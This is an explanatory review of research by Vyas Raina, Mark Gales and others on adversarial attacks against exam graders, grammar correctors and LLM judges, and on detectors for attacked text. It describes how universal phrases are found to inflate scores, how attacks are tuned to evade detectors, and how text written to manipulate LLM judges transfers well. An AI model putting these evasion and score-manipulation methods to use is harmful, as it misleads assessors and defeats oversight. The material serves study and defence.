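# Vyas Raina and Mark Gales on adversarial attacks against language systems and how to detect them

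## Adversarial attacks on text, and why exam boards care

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that causes a large, wrong change in its output. In 2013 researchers showed that neural networks for classifying images have this weakness, and systems that process text turned out to have it too. These systems include the programs that mark English-language exams. Some of these programs, called *graders*, predict a candidate's score directly, while others correct the candidate's grammar and count the corrections. Vyas Raina and Mark Gales began publishing on attacks against such programs at the University of Cambridge in 2020. They have since studied how to detect attacked text and why some texts are easier to attack than others.

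Gales is Professor of Information Engineering, according to the University of Cambridge's *Prof. Mark Gales* page. Raina began a PhD under Gales in October 2020 and presented their first joint paper that month at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. Both were still at Cambridge's ALTA Institute in May 2025, when they joined Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) in writing *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, a paper on attacking language models that take speech as input. ALTA (Automated Language Teaching and Assessment) is a virtual institute that brings together teams from computing, engineering, linguistics and language assessment.

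Cambridge Assessment, the university's exam board, funded the work. Qian notes in *About Me* that it funds the ALTA project. Raina and Gales (2022) acknowledge its support in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, and thank its English-language arm for data from Linguaskill Business, a test of spoken business English. The exam board has the most to lose if candidates can cheat an automated grader, so it was funding research into a threat to its own tests, and it supplied real candidates' answers for trying out the attacks.

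Raina's motive is broader than exams. In *Research Overview*, Raina describes the aim as "Safe AI", meaning methods to ensure that deployed models pose no threat in high-stakes settings. Gales's stated aim on the university page is instead to make speech systems simple and intuitive to use, with assessment as one of several applications.

### What counts as a small change

Let F be a trained classifier, x an input and δ the change that an attacker makes to it. Raina and Gales define a successful attack by two conditions:

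F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

G(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

The first condition requires the output to change. In the second, G measures how far the altered input is from the original, and ε is the largest distance that should go unnoticed. Without this limit, the first condition would be trivial to meet, since anyone can turn a positive film review into a negative one by writing a different review.

For images, G is easy to choose because a picture is a fixed grid of numbers, and an attacker can cap the change to each one. In one of their comparisons with image systems, Raina and Gales capped the change to each pixel value at 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. Pixel values can also change in small steps, so the attacker can calculate which direction increases the model's error, move every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeat. The result can look identical to the original. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack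 in NLP?*, the guide to an open-source library of attacks on natural language processing (NLP), shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a change too small for people to see.

Any change to a text is visible, because words cannot be altered by imperceptibly small amounts. Researchers therefore look for changes that keep the text similar, and TextAttack distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Some attacks keep the text looking almost the same by altering a few characters, as a typist might by mistake, though a spellchecker undoes many of these changes. Other attacks change the words but keep the meaning. Raina and Gales study word-level attacks because they are harder to detect. They measure the size of an attack by the number of words the attacker swaps, adds or deletes, which must not exceed a limit N. They also consider measuring the distance between *embeddings*,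 the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text internally, but a small distance there does not guarantee that a reader would miss the change.

Counting edits is a crude way to measure how much a text has changed, since adding "not" is a single edit and can reverse a sentence. The limit may also be generous. Raina and Gales set N at 25 for film reviews and 6 for Twitter messages, and six words can be a good part of a tweet. Their attacks make few edits by this count, but that doesn't mean a reader wouldn't notice them.

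The usual measure of an attack's strength is its *fooling rate*, the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. In an example from TextAttack, a classifier judged 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. An attack that introduces typos then reversed 128 of those judgements, a fooling rate of 81.5%, and cut the classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 14.5%. The reviews averaged 19 words, of which the attack changed about three.

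### Two attacks on one sentence

To see how word-level attacks work, suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

A *substitution attack* swaps words inside the text. Raina and Gales most often use PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). PWWS first measures each word's *saliency*, the amount by which the probability of the correct class falls when the attacker blanks out the word. For example, blanking out "wonderful" might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.45, a saliency of 0.45, while blanking out "acting" might lower it only to 0.82, a saliency of 0.08. The attacker then looks up each word's synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. Replacing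 "wonderful" with "terrific" might lower it to 0.65, and replacing "acting" with "playing" might lower it to 0.75.

PWWS then ranks the words by combining the two measurements:

rank score of word i = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

Here S is the list of saliencies, softmax is a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to one, and ΔPᵢ is the fall in probability from the best synonym for word i. "Wonderful" has the highest saliency and the largest fall in probability, so it is replaced first, followed by "acting". After these two edits, the review reads "The plot is thin, but the playing is terrific." If the probability has dropped to 0.46, the classifier labels the review negative, though any reader would still take it as praise.

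In a human evaluation, Ren and colleagues found that their altered texts kept the original meaning well and that people had difficulty noticing the changes. Both results depend on which synonyms are used. WordNet lists "howling" and "rattling" as synonyms of "wonderful", and the ranking formula does not exclude them.

A *concatenation attack* keeps the original words and adds others, usually at the end, as in "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful. Hollow thereby sector." For a text of L words and an attack of N words, the new input is w₁, …, w_L, w′₁, …, w′_N. This attack is three edits, about the same size as before, but a human reader would spot the addition at once, though that may not matter in an exam that no human marks.

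### What a candidate can and cannot do

PWWS is of little use to an exam candidate. It needs the model's output for each blanked-out word and each possible synonym, and it must start again with every new text. Even the simpler typo attack in TextAttack's example took an average of 32.7 queries to the classifier for each success. A candidate cannot submit thirty versions of an answer and compare their scores, or prepare changes to an answer before seeing the question.

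The candidate can memorise a phrase. The attack then has to be *universal*, meaning that one fixed δ works on almost any input. Concatenation suits this well because the same words can follow any answer. The attack also has to be *black-box*, meaning that the attacker knows nothing of the target model's internals. Candidates have a harder task than many black-box attackers because they cannot query the target freely.

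Success also means something slightly different for a grader, because its output is a number and not a class. Almost any edit will change the score somewhat, but the candidate only wants to raise it. The attacker therefore looks for the phrase δ that gives the highest average F(x + δ) over a large set of answers x. Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) did this in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, treating it as a form of candidate malpractice, and found a six-word phrase that raised the average score by almost one grade level.

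To find the phrase, an attacker needs a model to query. They can obtain or train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the real grader, preferably trained on similar answers and scores, and query it without limit. Even then, they can't try every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁴ six-word phrases. A greedy search needs far fewer trials. It tries every word as the first word of the phrase, keeps the one that raises the average score most, then does the same for the second word, and so on. Six rounds of 10,000 trials make 60,000, which an ordinary computer can manage. The search may not find the best phrase, but the attacker only needs one that is good enough. A tutor or a website could run the search once and pass the phrase on to thousands of candidates.

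The least certain assumption is *transfer*, that an attack will succeed on a model other than the one on which the attacker found it. There is some reason to expect this, because models that learn from similar data for the same task tend to pick up similar faults, and Ren and colleagues report that their altered texts transferred well between classifiers. But they chose substitutions separately for each text, so their result may not hold for a fixed phrase meant to raise exam scores. Researchers in the field often assume transfer. Ma and colleagues, for example, consider an attacker who can reach a deployed speech model only through its audio input, yet they find their attack with full access to the model's parameters. Each pair of models has to be tested to find out how much of an attack's strength carries over to an unfamiliar grader.

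### Detectors and their scores

An exam board could respond by retraining its grader to resist attacks. Raina and Gales point out that detection is easier because the deployed grader can stay as it is. A detector computes a number for each input and flags it as attacked if the number exceeds a threshold. Their detector checks the text's embedding for a trace, or "residue", of the attack, and they compare it with four other detectors.

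One detector relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "Hollow thereby sector" ought to score high. Another uses the classifier's uncertainty, on the theory that attacked inputs lie outside the range of real data, where predictions should be less certain. The *Mahalanobis distance* detector, which comes from work on images, measures how far an input's embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), the state of the art for text in 2022, replaces the rare words in an input with more common ones and measures how much the prediction changes. Attackers searching for damaging synonyms often end up with rare words, so a large change suggests that somebody has tampered with the text.

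Two quantities describe how well any of these detectors does. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacked, and *recall* is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags. A lower threshold generally buys recall at the expense of precision. F1 combines the two into one number, and F0.5 does the same with more weight on precision (P is precision, R is recall):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

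F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

For an exam board F0.5 is arguably the better guide, since a false accusation of cheating does more harm than one missed cheat.

A detector that flags every input still scores well above zero on both F1 and F0.5. If half the inputs in a test set are attacked, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 1/1.5 = 0.67 and an F0.5 of 0.625/1.125 = 0.56. Raina and Gales report the best F1 that each detector reaches at any threshold, and one available threshold is always low enough to flag everything. On a balanced test set, then, a detector with an F1 of 0.67 does no better than one that flags everything, and 0.80 is less impressive than it looks.

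Precision and F1 also depend on how common cheating is. A detector that catches 90% of attacked answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones has precision, recall and F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test set. If 100 of 10,000 candidates cheat, the same detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 990 honest candidates, so its precision falls to 0.08 and its F1 to 0.15.

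## Universal attacks on automated language assessment

### Raising a spoken test score

In 2020 Raina and colleagues attacked the grading of one of Linguaskill Business's five sections, in which a candidate talks about a set topic for up to a minute. Answers averaged 41 seconds and 79 words. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a grader predicts a score from 0 to 6. The scale matches the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), from A1 for beginners to C2.

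The grader used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each word of the transcript into an embedding that depends on the words around it. Further layers combined these embeddings into a score. The team trained ten copies of the grader on about 900 speakers, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions. They attacked the transcript because it contained most of the useful information. When they combined this grader with one for pronunciation and one for rhythm, the best mixture gave the text grader 83% of the weight.

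They found their phrase with a shortened greedy search. They used a simpler surrogate model to pick the 100 most promising words in the vocabulary, then tried only those words on one copy of the real grader. Finding six words took 600 trials. The attack was black-box in that the search did not use the grader's internals, but each trial required scoring the answers of a large group of speakers, which no exam candidate could do.

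The team then tested the phrase on 202 other speakers. Adding the six words to the end of each transcript raised the mean score from 3.49 to 4.33, while adding random words did not raise it. A 20-word phrase raised the mean to about 5.7, close to the maximum, though at that length the phrase made up a fifth of the average transcript. The six words also worked at the beginning of an answer (4.08) and in the middle (4.13). On another section of the test, and on the general version of Linguaskill, the gain was about half as large.

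Expert examiners had marked the same speakers. Without the phrase, 59.9% of the grader's scores were within half a grade of the examiners' scores, and with it only 27.2% were. Yet the correlation between the two sets of scores fell only from 0.749 to 0.700. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding the same amount c to every score leaves it unchanged:

corr(F(x) + c, y) = corr(F(x), y)

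Here F(x) is the grader's score and y is the examiner's. If every candidate gains 0.84, their order and the gaps between them stay the same, and only the overall level of the scores changes. The measured errors fit this explanation. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical gap between grader and examiner, was 0.727 before the attack. If the grader was right on average then, a flat rise of 0.84 would increase the error to √(0.727² + 0.84²) = 1.11, and the team measured 1.110. An exam board that checked its grader only by correlation would therefore miss most of the damage.

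All 202 speakers had the phrase added to their answers. In a real exam, perhaps a handful of candidates would use it, and they would score most of a CEFR level higher than honest candidates of the same ability.

The phrase raised the mean score from an older kind of grader by only 0.14. This grader feeds features, which are measurements of the transcript that experts chose in advance, into a statistical model called a Gaussian process. The team also built a neural network on the same features and searched for a second phrase aimed at the Gaussian process.

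| Grader | Mean score, no attack | With phrase found on BERT grader | With phrase found on Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT grader | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| Gaussian process on expert features | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Neural network on expert features | 3.70 | 3.84 | 4.23 |

The second phrase raised the Gaussian process's scores by 0.39, so expert features offer only partial protection. It raised the scores of the neural network using the same features even more, by 0.53, and hardly changed the BERT grader's. In this small comparison, a phrase transferred between graders that used the same information about the text, even when the models were of different kinds. An attacker whose surrogate model used different information from the target grader would have gained very little.

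The team's best detector also used the difference between the graders. It flagged answers that scored much higher with the BERT grader than with the Gaussian process, and reached an F0.5 of 0.8, compared with 0.56 for flagging every answer in a balanced test set. Perplexity and disagreement among the ten copies worked reasonably well. A check for off-topic answers did worst, because the phrase came after a relevant answer.

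Phrases designed to get past a known detector were slightly weaker. One that evaded the gap detector still raised the mean to 4.15, which is 79% of the original gain, and one that evaded the perplexity detector raised it to 4.22, which is 87%. Each phrase had to get past only one detector, and a board could use both.

Averaging the two graders' scores would also help. Based on the table, the first phrase would raise the average by about 0.49 instead of 0.84. The averaged score also agreed with the examiners better than either grader did alone, with a correlation of 0.774, so the board would lose no accuracy. An attacker who searched for a phrase that raises the average might do better.

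### Hiding grammatical errors

When a program that corrects grammar is used to assess English, the score is the number of words it inserts, deletes or replaces. Fewer edits count as better English, and a sentence with no edits counts as perfect. Raina, Lu and Gales (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, looked for a phrase that would make such a program leave errors uncorrected.

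Their main target was Gramformer, a freely available system for grammatical error correction (GEC), which they trained further on learners' exam scripts and other writing. They used part of the First Certificate in English (FCE) corpus, a collection of exam answers, to search for the phrase. They tested the phrase on the rest of that corpus and on two other standard test sets, CoNLL-14 and BEA-19, both drawn from student essays.

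Adding a four-word phrase after each sentence raised the number of FCE sentences that Gramformer left unedited by almost 40%, and more than doubled the number on the other two test sets. On FCE, recall, the share of human-annotated errors that Gramformer corrected, fell from 43.7% to 30.7%, a relative drop of about 30%. Precision, the share of its edits that were correct, hardly changed, from 51.6% to 51.3%. Even without an attack, Gramformer missed more than half of the annotated errors, so its edit count was already a rough measure of a candidate's grammar.

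The phrase worked best after a full stop, and less well after a comma, a colon or no punctuation. Raina and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data. Only 214,064 of some three million training examples contained a full stop before the end, so Gramformer was trained on few inputs of more than one sentence. If they are right, a board could block the strongest version of the attack by splitting each answer at its full stops and correcting every sentence separately, though they did not test this. Another practical weakness is that the phrase must follow every sentence. A very simple program could detect the same four words appearing ten times in a ten-sentence answer.

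To test transfer, the team tried a nine-word phrase found on Gramformer on Grammarly's GECToR, which works differently. GECToR labels each word with the change it needs, while Gramformer writes out a new sentence. The phrase raised the share of FCE sentences that GECToR left unedited from 44% to 50%. A phrase found on GECToR itself raised it to 55%, so the transferred phrase had a little over half the effect, and the proportion was similar on the other two test sets. This is better evidence of transfer than the spoken-test experiment, in which the phrase moved between copies of one grader. But the effect is modest, and two systems are too few to support the paper's conclusion that all GEC systems are susceptible.

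Gramformer was more confident on attacked sentences, the opposite of what uncertainty-based detectors are designed to catch, and unusually high confidence was the best sign of an attack. Most words in a learner's sentence need no correction, so a GEC system learns to copy its input most of the time. When the input contains an obscure word that the system cannot correct, it assigns a very high probability to copying the word. Perplexity worked less well than it might have, because learners' sentences contain mistakes and a language model already assigns them low probability without an attack.

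The team also searched for phrases that sounded natural enough to pass the perplexity detector. This requirement had weakened the attack on the spoken test, but here it made the attack stronger on all three test sets. Since a restriction can only remove options, the unrestricted greedy search had probably settled on a poor combination of words, and the restriction happened to lead it to a better one. The measured effects are therefore lower bounds on what these attacks can achieve, and a more thorough search would probably find stronger phrases.

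### Swapping pronouns

A candidate could also change words instead of adding them. In *Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Raina and Gales (2022) replaced male pronouns and titles with female ones, such as "he" with "she" and "Mr" with "Mrs", and counted Gramformer's edits before and after. They then made the opposite swap.

| Test set | Change in edits, male to female | Change in edits, female to male |
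|---|---|---|
| FCE | −7.2% | +64.3% |
| BEA-19 | −2.8% | +15.3% |
| CoNLL-14 | −0.5% | +14.8% |

Raina and Gales conclude that gender "worryingly" biases the system, but their FCE figures come from only 40 sentences that contained a male word to swap. After the swap, the average number of edits per sentence fell from 2.10 to 1.95. The total fell from 84 to 78, a difference that could come from two or three sentences.

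The 64.3% rise comes from 110 sentences, in which about 62 edits became 102. That is harder to attribute to chance, but the swap itself creates errors. English uses "her" both as an object ("I met her") and as a possessive ("her book"). Raina and Gales replaced it with "his" in both cases, so "I met her" became "I met his", which a good GEC system should correct. The opposite swap rarely causes this problem, because "him" and "his" both become "her". Some of the 40 extra edits may therefore correct mistakes that the experiment introduced. Swapping only "he" and "she", which always play the same grammatical role, would be a fairer test. The results point in the same direction across the three test sets, which suggests a gender bias, but they do not establish one.

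The swap would barely help anyone cheat, because most sentences contain no male pronoun. It reduced the average number of edits over the whole FCE test set only from 1.428 to 1.425. Raina and Gales also built a fixed dictionary of replacements for 14 common words. In the sentences it changed, it cut the edits by 5.7% on BEA-19 and 4.6% on CoNLL-14. Replacements for nouns, adjectives and adverbs had to match the original's part of speech but not its meaning, so a human examiner would probably find the result strange.

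### Language models as judges

General-purpose language models can now mark a text when instructed to, without training on examiner-scored answers. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) attacked such judges with short universal phrases in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*. They found that absolute scoring, in which the judge gives one text a mark, was far easier to manipulate than pairwise comparison, in which it chooses the better of two texts. In a comparison, the phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

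The phrases came from a small surrogate model and transferred to larger judges, including GPT-3.5, with mixed results. The texts were machine-written summaries and chat replies, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about exam answers. Pairwise comparison also requires N(N − 1) comparisons to compare every text with every other in both orders, where N is the number of texts. A thousand candidates would therefore need 999,000 comparisons, while absolute scoring would need a thousand marks.

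Newer judges are still vulnerable, although to different attacks. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks on a range of judges, including GPT-5 in a later version. After allowing for real changes in quality, attacks raised the scores GPT-5 gave in 83% of cases, but by only about 1.2 points out of ten on average. Models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage. Pairwise comparison was only partly safer. On translations, the strongest attack inflated absolute scores in about 95% of cases, while judges comparing pairs under the same attack failed to choose the better text about half the time.

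The strongest attack used fixed text written by people. Li and colleagues compared the full set of attacks on four judges, and phrases found by vocabulary search, the method Raina and Gales had used, transferred poorly to all of them. An exam board that uses a modern language model as a marker should therefore worry more about text written to manipulate the judge than about strings of odd words.

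### How close the experiments come to a real exam

Raina, Gales and their co-authors never attacked a live exam. The spoken-test grader was a research model, and Gramformer and GECToR are public tools that stood in for an exam board's own system. Li and colleagues came closest to testing a deployed marker when they attacked PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud service that scores AI-generated text. Standard attacks had little effect. A more elaborate one obtained about 8 out of 10 for a flawed answer, but this was a single answer and its scores varied widely between attempts.

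In the spoken-test experiment too, Raina and colleagues added the phrase to the transcript themselves, and they did not say how a candidate would get it there. The obvious way is to say it, but the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 19.5% on these candidates. If it misheard each word independently at that rate, it would get all six words right only about 27% of the time. A candidate could practise saying them clearly, but recognisers tend to favour likely sequences of words over odd phrases like this one. Ma and colleagues later attacked the audio itself, but they did not target exam graders.

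The effect on a real candidate's result also depends on who marks the test. Cambridge English says Linguaskill speaking uses "hybrid marking", by both human examiners and an automatic marker. In the older version of the test, according to Cambridge English's *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (2020), human examiners marked an answer when the computer had low confidence in its own mark.

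Cambridge's accounts of how the new version is marked differ. Cambridge English's *Quality Assurance for Linguaskill Speaking & Writing*, dated February 2025, describes only human marking, with at least three examiners sharing each candidate's five answers. Cambridge also describes automatic markers for the new certificated Linguaskill as still in development. If people mark every answer, a memorised phrase won't raise a candidate's score, and an examiner will hear it.

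Regulation limits the risk for some other exams. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, confirms that AI is not allowed to be the only marker for qualifications that Ofqual regulates. It also lists gaming among the possible harms of AI marking.

When a machine marks first and people check only the answers it marks with low confidence, an attack's effect on that confidence helps determine whether a person sees the answer. In the spoken test, the attack phrase made the scores from the ten copies of the grader differ more, so a rule based on uncertainty would have sent some of the attacked answers to an examiner. Gramformer's confidence rose under attack, so the same rule would have let those answers through.

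## Detecting attacked text by its residue

An attack can push a model's confidence up or down, so confidence alone is not a reliable sign of an attack. The embedding behind each prediction contains much more information, with 768 numbers per text in the models that Raina and Gales used. They presented their residue detector, which searches these numbers for signs of an attack, at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in Seattle in July 2022. Researchers had already built detectors of this kind for images, but the text detector FGWS used only the words and the classifier's output.

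### How an attack leaves a trace

In a text classifier, an encoder turns the text x into an embedding F_en(x), and a simpler output stage turns the embedding into a class.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) shows how the encoder spreads information over the 768 dimensions. It finds the direction in which the embeddings of ordinary texts vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on until there are 768 directions. These directions, q₁, …, q₇₆₈, are the eigenvectors of the embeddings' covariance matrix, ranked by their eigenvalues, which give the variance in each direction. A text's component in direction i is F_en(x)ᵀqᵢ.

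A good encoder puts nearly everything the output stage needs into the first few directions, so a successful attack has to change the text's components there. Raina and Gales argue that the attack will also disturb lower-ranked directions, which the output stage hardly uses, because the attacker can only choose words, and each word's effect passes through 12 non-linear layers trained on ordinary text. The very lowest directions should change little, because the encoder suppresses almost everything there.

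Take an invented example with three directions instead of 768. The classifier calls a film review positive if its first component is above zero.

| Review | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest praise | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Honest criticism | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Praise after an attack | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.92 |

The attack has pushed the first component below zero, so the classifier now calls the praise negative. That component alone does not give the attack away, since honest criticism has a negative value too. The second component does, because no honest review comes near 1.6. The last column comes from a linear classifier of the kind Raina and Gales use as their detector:

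P(adv|x) = σ(W·F_en(x) + b)

Here W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. With W = (0, 4, 0) and b = −4, the attacked review gets σ(4 × 1.6 − 4) = σ(2.4) = 0.92. The real detector has 769 parameters (768 weights and one constant), while the model it protects has about 110 million. Running the detector adds almost no computation, because the classifier has already computed the embedding.

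The argument explains why attacked texts would have larger components in certain directions, but not why those components would have a consistent sign, which a linear detector also needs. If half the attacks moved the second component to 1.6 and the other half to −1.6, no single weight on that component could separate them from unattacked reviews. Only an experiment can show whether real attacks give these components a consistent sign.

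### Results on five datasets

Raina and Gales paired every training text with an attacked version of itself, trained the detector to tell the two apart, and tested it on new texts from the same dataset. They did this for five datasets. Four are for classification: film reviews (IMDB), Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions, news stories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). They attacked these with the synonym attack PWWS, replacing at most 6 to 40 words, and fooled the classifiers 52% to 77% of the time. The fifth dataset consists of transcripts from the Linguaskill Business speaking test, where adding a fixed three-word phrase raised the average score by 0.51.

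| Dataset | Residue | Perplexity | FGWS | Mahalanobis distance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Twitter | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| AG News | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| DBpedia | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Linguaskill Business | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The figures are F1 scores. Residue scores highest on four datasets and third on DBpedia, behind uncertainty and FGWS. The DBpedia classifier was right on 99.2% of ordinary texts, so it was probably usually very confident, and even a slight loss of confidence may have stood out. The uncertainty scores are also slightly inflated, since Raina and Gales tried several measures and reported the best.

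Residue did worst on Twitter and DBpedia, the two datasets whose classifiers Raina and Gales built on a language model called ELECTRA. It scored at least 0.91 on the other three, whose classifiers used BERT. With so few datasets, the difference could equally come from the texts, but an exam board should not assume that the method works as well on every encoder.

The 0.99 on the speaking test is less impressive than it looks, because the attack added the same three words to every transcript, in both training and testing. Searching for those three words would have caught every attack. A harder test for an exam board would use phrases that were not in the detector's training data.

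Perplexity's F1 score is barely above the 0.67 that a detector gets by flagging everything. Raina and Gales computed perplexity with an older, recurrent language model, which may explain part of the failure. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it against PWWS attacks using the stronger GPT-2 and allowing 10% false alarms. It caught 66% of attacks on AG News but only 33% on IMDB, so the method still does poorly on long reviews with a better language model. *RTD-Guard* also reports F1 scores for FGWS of 0.91 and 0.89 on the same two datasets, close to those in the table, which suggests that Raina and Gales tested their main rival fairly.

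### Where the residue lies

To find which directions reveal an attack, Raina and Gales kept only five neighbouring directions of the Twitter embeddings and trained a new detector on them. They measured how well the detector and the emotion classifier worked, then repeated this with the next five directions. The classifier did best with the top directions, while the detector did best with those ranked roughly 5 to 10.

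This fits the theory well. The centres of six classes span at most five dimensions, so a classifier of six emotions needs few directions beyond the first five, and the attack shows up in the directions ranked just below them. "Middle-ranked" is a loose description, though, because places 5 to 10 out of 768 are near the top. The experiment shows which directions contain information about an attack, but a detector given all 768 may use different ones.

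Their second claim is that residue appears only when inputs change in discrete steps, as words do. To test it, they attacked the Twitter classifier in a way that no real attacker could. They skipped the words and adjusted the numbers that represent them by tiny amounts. This attack fooled the classifier 73% of the time, about as often as word swaps did (77%), with changes roughly a tenth of the size. They summarised the residue as

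N_σ = (1/I) Σᵢ |ρᵢ(attacked) − ρᵢ(original)| / sᵢ

where ρᵢ is the average size of the component in direction i, sᵢ is its standard deviation among original texts, and I is the number of directions. Word swaps shifted the components by an average of 1.201 standard deviations, and the continuous attack by 0.676. Word-based attacks left more residue on the other four datasets as well.

N_σ is a poor guide to whether the detector will work. DBpedia has the largest value for a word-based attack, 1.355, but the lowest F1. IMDB has a value of only 0.181 and an F1 of 0.91. The continuous attack on Twitter has an N_σ more than three times that of word swaps on IMDB, yet the detector's F1 is 0.67, no better than flagging everything. The measure averages over all directions and ignores signs, so it can miss a strong, consistent shift in a few directions, which is what a linear detector needs.

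The image experiments are better evidence. On ordinary photographs, with the change to each pixel value capped at 12 out of 255, residue scored 0.68 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.72. Raising the cap to 48 increased the score for Mahalanobis distance to 0.87 and left residue in last place. Raina and Gales then reduced every pixel value to one of four levels, so that the smallest possible change was about 85, and adapted PWWS to swap one level for the next. Against 400 swaps, residue scored 0.84 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.72. The performance of residue therefore depends more on how the input can change than on whether it is an image or text.

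### New attacks and informed attackers

Raina and Gales tested whether a detector trained on one kind of attack also catches another. They took the Twitter detector, which was trained only on synonym swaps, and ran it on messages with a three-word phrase added to the end of each. Its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.84 on the swaps. They conclude that different attacks leave similar residue and that a defender need not know which kind to expect.

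One successful transfer is weak evidence for this. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tried six transfers with their own embedding-based detector. Five gave F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92. In the sixth, from an attack that introduces typos to a stronger one that replaces whole words, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65. They attribute the drop to the difference in strength. Raina and Gales trained on an attack with a fooling rate of 77% and tested on one with 59%, so their transfer may have been in the easier direction.

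In an earlier study, *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of attacked models to infer how the attacker had worked. The classifiers were 75% accurate at telling whether an attack had changed words or characters, and 74% accurate at telling whether the attacker had inside access to the model, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that different kinds of attack leave distinguishable traces, even if the traces have enough in common for one detector to catch several kinds.

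Xie and colleagues also tested their classifiers on datasets they had not used for training, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. Their task differs from detecting an attack, but Raina and Gales always tested on the same dataset they trained on. An exam board would probably have to train a new detector for each test it runs.

An attacker may also know about the detector. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, a 2021 paper on another detector, pointed out that earlier work on text had considered only attackers who did not. Raina and Gales tested an informed attacker by repeating their attacks and rejecting any word that set off the detector. The fooling rate fell from 0.70 to 0.19 on IMDB and from 0.77 to 0.23 on Twitter, and across the four classification datasets the attacks kept 25% to 30% of their strength. On the speaking test, the evasive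 phrase still raised scores by 0.23, or 45% of the original gain.

The search discarded each offending word on its own. Because the detector is linear in the embedding, a more determined attacker might do better by looking for combinations of words whose effects on its score cancel out. The defender could also retrain the detector on the evasive attacks, which Raina and Gales did not do.

Research on images gives reason for caution about this kind of detection. Hendrycks (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that attacked images put abnormal weight on the lowest-ranked principal components. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced the effect to a quirk of one set of handwritten digits and showed that an attacker could leave those components untouched. Detectors inside large language models have also failed against attackers who adapt. In *How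 Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one such detector blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 that an adaptive attacker produced.

### Detectors that need no attacked examples

Raina and Gales acknowledge that their detector, unlike most competing detectors, needs attacked texts for training. For DBpedia, that meant attacking 560,000 entries. Slower attacks would make this impractical. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) report in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that one of their attacks took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples. They add that attacked texts are scarce in the real world, so a defender can't simply collect them.

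Their own detector, robust density estimation (RDE), learns only from ordinary texts. It applies a non-linear form of PCA to the classifier's embeddings, keeps the leading directions, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class after excluding outliers. RDE flags a text as attacked if it is improbable under this distribution. It discards low-ranked directions as noise, which seems to contradict the residue idea. But if it keeps more directions than the few the classifier needs, it may pick up the same signal in those ranked just below them.

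Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, replaced the bell-shaped distribution with a measure of how deep a text lies among ordinary ones. They also found useful signs of attack in earlier layers of the encoder, which the residue detector does not use. Tuck and Verma blanked out important words one at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. Their detector reached at least 85% accuracy in 13 of 18 settings, though it too needs attacked examples for training.

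The strongest results of 2026 come from RTD-Guard, a detector by Zhu and colleagues that does not use the classifier's internals. It uses a version of ELECTRA, a model originally trained to spot words that another model had replaced. It blanks out the five most suspicious words and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. This takes two queries to the classifier and no attacked examples. RTD-Guard did best in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The table compares F1 scores against the PWWS attack.

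| Detector | Trains on attacked texts | Needs the classifier's internals | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | Yes | Yes | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| RDE | No | Yes | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| RTD-Guard | No | No | 0.93 | 0.95 |

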